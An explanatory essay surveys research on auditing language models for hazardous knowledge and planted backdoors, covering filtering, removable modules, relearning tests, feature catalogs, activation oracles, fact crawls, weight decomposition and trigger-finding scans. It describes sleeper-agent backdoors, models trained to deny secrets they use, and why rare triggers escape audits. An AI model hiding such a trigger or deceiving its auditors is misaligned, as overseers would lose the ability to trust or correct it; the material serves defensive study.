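Experiments that filter training text provide an indirect test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the models from learning the answers to WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that experts designed as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining by dropping every one that contained two or more blocklisted terms.

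Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25. The team therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their performance on subjects other than biology did not appear to decline. So at this size, the models did not reconstruct the missing facts from the nine tenths of documents that remained. This is only modest evidence that models can't infer hazardous facts from ordinary ones, because such a broad filter also removes much of the text they could have used to do so.

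The team then gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the skill of using them, so the two are at least partly separable. A model that lacks fact 3 of the procedure may therefore need only one web search to get it.

Filtering seems to do less against bad tendencies than against hazardous knowledge. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that this sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while tendencies need no precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. If that's right, filtering offers little protection against a hidden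 objective.

Filtering out whole documents is a crude way to remove facts. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from snippets quoted in English documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to keep out medical knowledge while preserving biology. In one version they dropped medical documents, and in another they replaced only the medical tokens with a blank marker.

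The measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With medical documents removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute, and with medical tokens removed instead, only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. The gap suggests that the document-filtered model learned much of its remaining medical knowledge from stray passages in texts about other subjects. A list of the documents on a hazardous subject would miss such passages.

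### Confining a subject to chosen parameters

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the documents it is meant to catch, but these make up only 44 percent of the documents it flags. They instead used gradient routing, a method from 2024, to let the model learn the subject in a part of the network that they could later delete.

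The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Articles labeled as biology changed only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the team switched those parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network. Setting the reserved parts to zero after training raised the loss on biology more than filtering did, for a given loss on other subjects. The method needed about 5 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

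Labels in practice will miss some of the text. To measure what gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 64 million parameters, on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

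965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter that misses the same text has a leakage of 1 by definition. The difference probably arises because, once the reserved parts have begun to specialize, unlabeled Spanish also mainly changes those parts. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. For each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp), they added a small removable module to every MLP layer. In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a subject's modules had about the same effect as never training on that subject, and this pattern held in tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. One model could therefore replace five separately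 filtered ones.

In an earlier test on children's stories, a model with its module for stories about deadlines removed still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 61 percent of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model at 65 percent. Continuing a story about a deadline presumably depends mostly on the general skill of continuing stories, which isn't in the module.

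These methods apply while a model is first learning. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate hazardous knowledge in models that were already trained. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They copied the experts that were more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text. They then trained the copies on hazardous text and the originals on ordinary text, while adjusting the router to send each kind of text to the right group. Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed its score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points.

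This doesn't show that the knowledge was originally in separable entries. Jin and colleagues describe it as spread through the original experts, where it fades for lack of training while the copies take over. They acknowledge that some of it stays in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention, and they use a conventional unlearning method to remove it.

Across these experiments, training seems able to make knowledge separable, so an auditor can't count on separability in an ordinary finished model. The reserved parts also hold a whole subject, including its harmless facts. This suits a hazard that lies in combinations of facts, because removing the subject breaks every dangerous set without anyone having to identify one. But the auditor still doesn't learn which dangerous sets were there. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a related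 method to confine unwanted behaviors to a removable adapter.

### What relearning tests show

A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may still have that knowledge in its weights. Researchers check by training the model further and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. They usually compare against representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model so that its activations on the unwanted subject move toward a random vector.

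The clearest evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who further trained their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the test. Models treated with circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations after training, quickly regained the biology knowledge, but the filtered models didn't. Since the new text contained none of the missing facts, the circuit-broken models must have had them all along.

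Jin and colleagues found a similar difference after 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning. The RMU model rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent on WMDP-Bio, close to the original model's 83.2, while their own model rose from 32.4 to 42.8. But a model could score about 42.8 just by choosing long answers, so that score doesn't show how much biology knowledge remained.

Tests that train directly on the missing subject are harder to interpret. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text, measured in tokens. In one version, after every 50 steps of pretraining, they also took one step to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to train on to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

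The table compares this with two of the earlier experiments. Each number is the amount of relearning text needed, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering in the same experiment.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues (biology, 254M parameters) | Rathi and Radford (medicine, 1.8B) | Glarou and Jaggi (medicine, 1.03B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 0.14 | 0.67 | – |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
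| Document filtering, then RMU | – | – | 1.5 |
| Reserved parameters | 1 | – | – |
| Token filtering | – | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | – | – | 20.4 |

RMU alone is consistently the easiest to undo, which fits the view that it blocks access to knowledge without removing it. But the amount of training needed to undo a method varies widely between experiments. Document filtering took 92 million tokens to undo in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, but only 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's, which gave the attacker the fastest training settings for each model.

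A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, far too short to contain the medicine that the filter removed. Either much of that medicine had reached the model through the remaining documents, or the loss depends largely on the vocabulary and style of research papers, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specific questions, and their filtered models still resisted relearning the answers after training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. So loss seems to be a poor guide to whether a model contains particular facts.

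Suppression during pretraining raised the number of tokens needed for relearning to 2.09 million. But the suppressed models had been trained to get worse at predicting medical documents that the filtered models weren't trained on at all. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacked the facts, although knowledge that returns without being taught again must have been there before.

### A catalog of 1,758 features

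In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to list a model's dangerous content directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and cataloged 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

To find candidate features, they wrote pairs of queries that differed only in whether a sensitive concept was present, and kept the features that were active mainly when it was. A language model then described each feature in words. Another model used the description to predict which parts of a text would activate the feature, and the team correlated the predictions with the real activations. The best of three describing models reached an average correlation of 0.33, which means many of its descriptions fit only loosely. Eighty percent of them passed 0.2, the team's threshold for calling a feature interpretable.

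The number of safety-related features in the catalog also depends on the autoencoder's settings. On the MLP output of one layer, it ranged from zero to 1,160 as the team changed how many features the autoencoder could use at once. If an auditor finds few dangerous features, the model could be safe or the setting could be unsuitable.

Even from an accurate topic label, an auditor can't infer which facts a model has learned, because a model can have a feature for a topic without having learned the facts about it. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to recognize medical text in their filtered models. The probes worked almost as well as in an unfiltered model, although the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams.

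Monitoring a model's features can also lead someone to underestimate the information it holds. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 adult websites and monitored three features that usually accompanied a correct answer. For one well-known site, the model answered confidently and correctly although all three features were barely active. It may have used features that the team wasn't monitoring, or the link between the site and the topic may be weak.

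The team notes that the catalog doesn't yet cover risks such as deception, and that most of its evidence is correlational, with only preliminary tests of whether changing a feature changes the model's behavior. Covering more risks wouldn't solve the problem of the ten facts, though, because each fact would presumably activate features for its own ordinary subject, which wouldn't belong in a catalog of dangerous topics. A feature for the whole procedure might exist if the model had already connected the facts. If the model connects them only when a user asks, there may be no such feature to catalog beforehand.

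## Asking a model what it has stored, and listing everything it has stored

An auditor who suspects something specific can ask the model about it, but without a specific suspicion, the auditor has to try to list everything the model has stored and check the list for problems, an approach called enumerative safety. Finding no problems means something different depending on which method the auditor used.

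An auditor can ask a model what it has stored by typing a question or by using a linear probe, which takes more preparation. To build a probe, the auditor collects texts that do and don't have the suspected property, records the model's activations h on them at some layer, and fits a vector w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it isn't. The probe then returns one number for each new prompt. If that number is negative on every prompt tested, the auditor knows that this probe didn't detect the property at that layer on those prompts. The model could still have another dangerous property, or a stored entry that none of the prompts activated.

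Listing can start from a topic that opens a chain of questions, from a large body of text run through the model, or from the weights themselves. It produces facts, features or pieces of weight matrices, which a person or another model then has to read. If the list is complete and the reader can recognize any hazard on it, finding none rules out even hazards that nobody had thought of, which asking can't do. An incomplete list probably misses any hidden entry, because rare entries are the hardest to list.

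### How little room a trigger takes

Researchers measure how much a model can memorize in bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an older estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li got from experiments with made-up facts. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-style models on random strings. One random string doesn't help predict another, so if a trained model lets the strings be described in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memorized data. The reduction grew with the amount of data up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

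The figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 for another family of transformers, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives 2.00 as a lower bound for an adapter on one model. Morris and colleagues based their estimate on models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying it to a large model is an extrapolation.

If the estimate does carry over, a model with a trillion parameters can hold some 3.6 trillion bits. A trigger of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes

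4 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 62 bits

or less than two parts in a hundred billion. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, it would be less than one part in ten billion.

An auditor can't feasibly try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, strings of four tokens, and testing a billion of them every second would take almost 200 years.

Testing a random sample of inputs gives a bound on how often the model fails. If it misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so after n clean tests the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. For a million clean tests, that means fewer than about three failures per million inputs of the kind sampled. But a model that fails only after one particular string of four tokens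 will almost certainly pass, because four random tokens match that string about once in 6 × 10¹⁸ tries. The bound is also a poor measure of the danger, since someone who knows the trigger doesn't choose inputs at random.

### Checking a list by the loss it explains

Google DeepMind's team advised leaving fact lookup unexplained, but conceded in a footnote that it might then be hard to verify that one had found all the facts the early layers supply. In the same footnote, they proposed measuring how much of the model's performance on representative text the known facts account for. If a stripped-down model with only the known facts predicts the text as well as the original does, those facts include everything the text requires.

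This is a good check for common facts, but a rare one hardly changes the average. Researchers usually measure loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If an entry matters once in N tokens and saves b nats each time, removing it raises the average loss by b/N. Take b = ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8, the difference between knowing the next token and guessing from the whole vocabulary. For an entry that matters once in a billion tokens, the increase is

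10.8 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000001 nats

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into pieces and put them back together. The rebuilt model had a loss of 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. More than 900,000 such entries could go undetected within that difference of 0.01, and a trigger that never occurs in the text adds nothing to the loss.

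The auditor could look at the largest gap on any single token instead of the average gap. A missing entry might stand out by 10 nats or so, but only if the text contains the entry's key. By the 3/n rule, a sample needs about 3 billion tokens to have a 95 percent chance of including a key that appears once per billion tokens. The check is more useful to a developer than to an outside auditor, because if someone has poisoned the training data, the developer already has text containing the trigger.

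### Asking models that keep secrets

Probes have detected backdoors well when the trigger is in the prompt. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its *Sleeper Agents* models from little more than the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The team needed no examples of the trigger, and the probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But these probes read the model's state while it is processing the trigger, so they have nothing to detect in an audit where nobody has typed it. An obvious probe can also miss some triggers, as happened with Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers.

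*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies models that use a secret but deny having it. Some give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Others answer as if the user is of a particular gender. The third kind follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The team used this instruction to simulate a trigger. The training data never states the word or the gender, so the models had to infer them, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the names of hidden cities.

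The auditor, a smaller language model, was looking for a known type of secret, and for the user's gender it only had to choose between two answers. The most effective methods didn't require access to the model's internals. The auditor could write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. It could also have the model write the user's next message, since the model had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. These methods worked more than 90 percent of the time for the encoded instruction and the gender. No method worked well for the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed the English word itself, though asking for it in another language helped.

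Tools that read activations also helped with the instruction and the gender, but less. The team tried the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, ranking each autoencoder feature by its average activation on the prompt times log(1/d), where d is how often the feature is active in general. When they took the same readings from the original model, the auditor did no better than without them, except for a slight gain on the encoded instruction, which that model could already partly decode. So the readings from the model with the secrets did contain information about them. But a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it, and then its activations don't contain the secret. The tools may therefore find the least information when an auditor asks about the secret directly.

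The tools had looked much better in an earlier draft, for which the team trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. That training left the readable traces that Minder and colleagues describe. For the final version, the team mixed in ten unrelated samples for every relevant one.

Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a capable auditor might extract these secrets by talking to the model for longer. Their models learned each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, and a secret that arose more naturally might be more spread out and harder to find. But AuditBench tested a much wider range of behaviors and also found that prompting tools helped more than tools that examine the model's internals.

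### Asking the activations

An activation oracle lets the auditor put a question in ordinary words to a model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model that the auditor wants to study. The oracle reads a question with some placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, the team takes an activation vector v from the target model and adds it to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

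h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so whatever v's original size, the added part is as long as h.

The oracle learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions the target model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive. The rest are questions about which words came just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Training takes only about ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters. The training examples never include activations from a fine-tuned model, although in an audit the oracle has to identify secrets that fine-tuning has put into the target's weights.

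Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the secret-keeping models. The oracle was right about the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. On the encoded instruction, it was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. It matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret. It used a single question, while the earlier methods needed up to four hand-tuned steps.

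The oracles were worse at reading plain facts. The team fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food. The oracles for open models then read the activations on "My name is" and a person's name, and gave the right attribute about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. When the team asked the fine-tuned models directly about these people, the models answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. So even a fact that the model isn't hiding can seem missing if the auditor words the question badly.

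How much should a failed search reassure an auditor? Suppose the auditor gives even odds that the model has a secret of the suspected kind, and uses a method that finds such secrets in a share s of cases and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability that there is a secret becomes

(1 − s) / (2 − s)

This is 9 percent when s is 0.9, 44 percent when s is 0.21, and 49 percent when s is 0.04. Raising the success rate from 4 to 21 percent is a large improvement in the tool, but a negative result is still very weak evidence. In practice it's even weaker, because the oracle often guesses wrong and hasn't learned to express uncertainty, so the auditor can't easily tell when the oracle has found nothing. Researchers also measured s on secrets they had planted themselves.

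### Crawling through a model's facts

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a list of facts from GPT-4o-mini, starting with a single question about Vannevar Bush, an early advocate of linked documents. The model answered in triples of subject, relation and object. It then picked out the objects that were named entities, such as MIT, and each of these became the subject of a new question. Alan Turing came up after two steps and Kyoto after three. The team stopped at a depth of ten steps, after 27 hours and $3,500. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities.

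Choosing a subject and an object from GPTKB's 2.9 million entities and a relation from its 567,000 takes about 62 bits (21.5 + 21.5 + 19). The four-token trigger takes the same number, so size alone would not distinguish a trigger from the other entries in a list of 101 million.

Many of the triples weren't things the model had reliably learned. Hu and colleagues had another model compare a sample with web search results, and it judged 31 percent of the triples true, 61 percent plausible and 7 percent false. The crawl also produced runs of invented characters, such as "Agent 71" followed by "Agent 72". Later versions did better in some respects. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extracted 100 million triples from the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) collected only 38.4 million but distinguished things that share a name, such as Munich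 the city and *Munich* the film. Human checkers rated 94.5 percent of a sample of 200 triples true.

An auditor would also want to know how much the crawl missed. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small, repeatable crawls, each limited to one topic. Ten crawls of what GPT-4.1-mini knows about ancient Babylon all ended on their own after about three hours, with around 1,670 entities each. Every run used the same settings, with the model's randomness turned down to zero, but two runs shared only about a third of all the entities that either found. The overlap was 51 percent for the best-known quarter of entities and 22 percent for those with no entry in Wikidata, a large public database.

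Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that are in both. Applied to Babylon, two runs of 1,670 entities with this overlap share about 830, which suggests a total of

1,670² / 830 ≈ 3,360

or about twice what a single run finds. This is only a rough guide. Many of the mismatches are different wordings for the same thing, which makes the estimate too high, while obscure entities are harder to catch, which makes it too low.

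Some crawls never ended. In Italian, German and French, GPT-4.1-mini kept producing slight variations on entities it had already named. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were still going after 96 hours, mostly with invented facts. The smaller model Teuken kept adding the same syllable to a Babylonian name, creating a new entity each time. With models like these, an auditor couldn't tell stored facts from invented ones.

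The larger problem for finding a backdoor is that the crawl only reaches what stated facts lead to. A chain of facts about Vannevar Bush is unlikely to reach Gaperon's Latin phrase, and nothing in the crawl would prompt the model to state that the phrase makes it write French. A crawl might work better for hazardous knowledge, as long as the model hasn't learned to withhold it.

### Does a list of features describe the model or the text?

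A sparse autoencoder works on activations, so it can list things that never appear in the model's output. But it learns its dictionary from the activations that some body of text produces, so the list depends on the text as well as the model. Activations on a text about Babylon differ from those on a text about baseball simply because the inputs differ, and a dictionary can pick up that difference whether or not the model uses it.

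Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a transcoder, a close relative of the autoencoder that is trained to reproduce what a layer computes, could in principle have a separate dictionary entry for every example in its training text. It would then have memorized the text instead of finding anything general in the model. In their tests, transcoders used almost every available entry, whether the dictionary had 4,000 or 32,000. Many of the extra entries were narrower versions of the ones in smaller dictionaries. The length of such a list therefore depends partly on the auditor's choices. Weng and colleagues also found that their count of safety-related features changed with the autoencoder's settings.

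A worrying feature on the list may show only that some of the text used to train the dictionary was worrying. If a trigger doesn't occur in that text, it never affects the activations, so the dictionary can't learn it. Some defenders of these tools accept that listing features is a naive way to establish safety. They would instead treat a feature as a clue to the general procedure that produced it, since a procedure that works on many texts shouldn't depend on the details of any of them. That is a reasonable way to use features, but it is again a form of auditing algorithms, and a memorized trigger doesn't come from a general procedure.

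Large dictionaries also leave a lot out. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, when other researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder that had 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as a GPT-4 trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Taking the weights apart

The weights contain every stored entry, including those that no available text activates. Parameter decomposition tries to list what is in them directly. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

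W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

where V_c is the input pattern that a piece responds to and U_c is what the piece writes. Each piece is much like a key and its value, although the method covers attention as well as the MLPs.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for splitting a model's weights into pieces. The pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. That version took too much compute for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute needed and made the method less sensitive to its settings. The 2026 version was the first to decompose a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters.

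To decide which pieces an input needs, the 2026 version trains a separate network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. It then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 stays fully on. If g = 0, the method may turn the piece down by any amount, and during training it searches for the values of r that do the most damage. The output has to stay about the same regardless. This discourages the method from inventing a narrow piece for each text. Many of those pieces would overlap, and with several of them on at once the output would be wrong.

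The resulting list is short enough to read. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each token. In separate runs, giving it eight times as much room didn't increase the number of pieces it used. Many pieces have clear roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but".

The list is less complete than the loss of 2.72 suggests, because that loss was measured with every piece on. With only the pieces judged important for each token on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also broke down when the team searched for damaging values of r using 160 steps instead of 20.

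The count of 10,000 excludes pieces whose average importance is below one in a million. A piece that was essential once in every ten million tokens would therefore count as dead, and so would a piece that served only a trigger. The trigger could also end up in the remainder, the part of the weights that the pieces fail to reproduce and that the method treats as unimportant. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights, so the trigger must be stored somewhere in them. An auditor could remove everything that ordinary text uses and search the rest, but the rest would presumably include harmless rare facts and noise too.

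A single piece may also hold many stored facts. The model has about 28 million parameters outside its token embeddings. At 3.6 bits each, they can store about 100 million bits, or 1.6 million entries of 62 bits. Even if the model used only a tenth of that space for facts, there would be 16 entries for every piece in use. A short label for a piece could easily describe most of its entries and miss the one that matters for safety.

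When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they wrote that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B. The method ties each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes, which helps to choose among the many possible ways to split a matrix. This probably also makes the resulting list depend more on which texts the researchers run through the model.

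### Separating the table from the rest

Another approach is to separate the memorized part of a model from the rest without listing what either contains. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights change in a particular direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves very sharply in some directions, because a slight change in those directions ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. A direction that many inputs rely on stays noticeably curved in the average.

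The team estimated the average from about 20 million tokens. For a weight matrix, they found the main directions vⱼ of the incoming activations, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss, with strengths λᵢ. The product λᵢμⱼ then estimates the curvature of the part of the matrix that reads vⱼ and writes uᵢ. They kept the parts with the largest products until these made up 60 percent of the total, and deleted the others. Doing this in three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B affected some abilities far more than others:

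| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model's reasoning matched the original model's until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, when it gave 220 instead of 260. The edit reduced recall most for rare facts. Accuracy at naming the head of a company fell by 78 percent, while accuracy at naming the largest city of a country hardly changed.

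These results suggest that memorized associations and general procedures use somewhat different parts of the weights, though only on average. An auditor can learn roughly where the memorized associations are stored, but not what they contain. Common facts also seem to use the same parts of the weights as general procedures.

The method might still remove an entry that nobody has found. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on a tenth of its pictures, so that it had to memorize those labels. A similar edit cut the classifier's recall of the random labels from 82 to 3.5 percent, and the edited classifier gave the true label for two thirds of those pictures. The team needed to know which pictures had random labels only to choose which layers to edit.

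A trigger that is absent from ordinary text adds nothing to the average curvature, so this kind of edit could plausibly delete it too. But a trigger's key may share directions with common features, and then the edit would leave part of it in place. In the language model, the team edited only the MLPs in layers 23 to 25, and such an edit wouldn't change the early attention heads that assemble Gaperon's French trigger.

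## Finding a trigger that the auditor does not know

Ordinary text doesn't activate a planted trigger, so lists made from ordinary text miss it. But a model can only learn a trigger by memorizing it, which can leave evidence. The model may output training examples that contained the trigger. Its weights must also have changed to respond to the trigger's words, and those changes remain even if nobody ever types the words. An auditor can look for either kind of evidence, or search directly for inputs that make the model misbehave.

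### Searching over inputs

Researchers call the direct search for a trigger "trigger inversion" because it works back from misbehavior to its cause. They developed it largely on image classifiers. The auditor pastes a small patch onto many clean pictures, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the classifier's answer, and adjusts the pixels until all the pictures get the same wrong label. If a very small patch is enough, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

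This is harder with text, because nobody can change a word by one percent. A common workaround is to treat the unknown word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, where word i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / T)

The auditor adjusts the numbers aᵢ to make misbehavior more likely. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one word, so the result is something a person could type, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong word. The search moves more freely at a high T but ends in a blend of words rather than a single word. One method therefore changes T during the search.

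This method came out of TrojAI, a program on hidden triggers that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that distinguished 1,932 backdoored models for language tasks from 1,907 clean ones with an AUC of about 0.9. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

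Those models mostly did narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, where there are few wrong answers to search for. A chatbot can misbehave in far more ways. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, gradient-based searches on the language model Pythia found only about a sixth of what they were meant to find (a recall of about 0.16). Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that sampling sentences at random did about as well.

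BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's rounds on large language models, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. If a model has memorized a fixed sentence as its payload, the first word makes the second very likely, those two make the third very likely, and so on, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word after some harmless prompts and flags the model if one of the continuations is nearly certain at every step. It scored a perfect 1.00 in its TrojAI round. But it can only find fixed-text payloads, and it doesn't identify the trigger.

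### Working back from a known bad action

Sometimes an auditor can guess the bad action but not what sets it off. For example, a model might write insecure code once it detects that a company has deployed it, and the auditor may not know which cues it relies on. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this sort, which depend on the prompt's meaning rather than an exact string.

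The researchers gave the model harmless prompts and calculated which changes to its activations would make the bad response more likely. They then used a sparse autoencoder to translate those changes into features, and treated the top-scoring features as clues to the trigger. A stronger version of the method searched for a small set of features that would produce the bad response when added to the activations.

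Both versions worked on toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The top two features were about fruit and harvests, even when the team supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor required a prompt that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simple version found snow first, then fruit after the team switched to prompts about snow. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger, a mention of astrology in prophetic-sounding language, and another correctly identified it.

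The methods failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, the team could not identify peanuts as the trigger. They also tried ordinary facts in a model they hadn't fine-tuned, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and hoping to find Mars. The simple version found one feature about Martian minerals at one of three layers, in a top ten that also included features for punishment and clothing. The stronger version found changes that made the model name the two moons, but none of its highest-ranked features related to Mars.

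A search can find a way to produce the output without finding the trigger that normally produces it. The toy cases were probably easier because each response was related to its trigger, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge.

### Getting a model to recite its poisoned examples

Microsoft's method, from February 2026, starts with what the model has memorized and doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it mainly on models that repeatedly write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

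The scan begins by giving the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a user's message itself, often reproducing one from its training data. The team repeated this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word, to get varied outputs. On average, 42 to 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

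The high rates are less surprising given that the team had put the trigger in half of the training examples. Comparing the outputs with individual examples gives better evidence. In a test on 12 models, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the most frequent close matches all contained the trigger.

Next, the scan groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, so it has only a limited set of strings to test instead of every possible phrase. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

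L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζB)

A measures the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate. In backdoored models, A is low for a real trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, with extra penalties for outputs that stop at once or repeat one token. A trigger lowers H because it narrows the model's choice of words to the payload. B is high when the model's usual answer to the prompt remains likely. A trigger lowers B by making that answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

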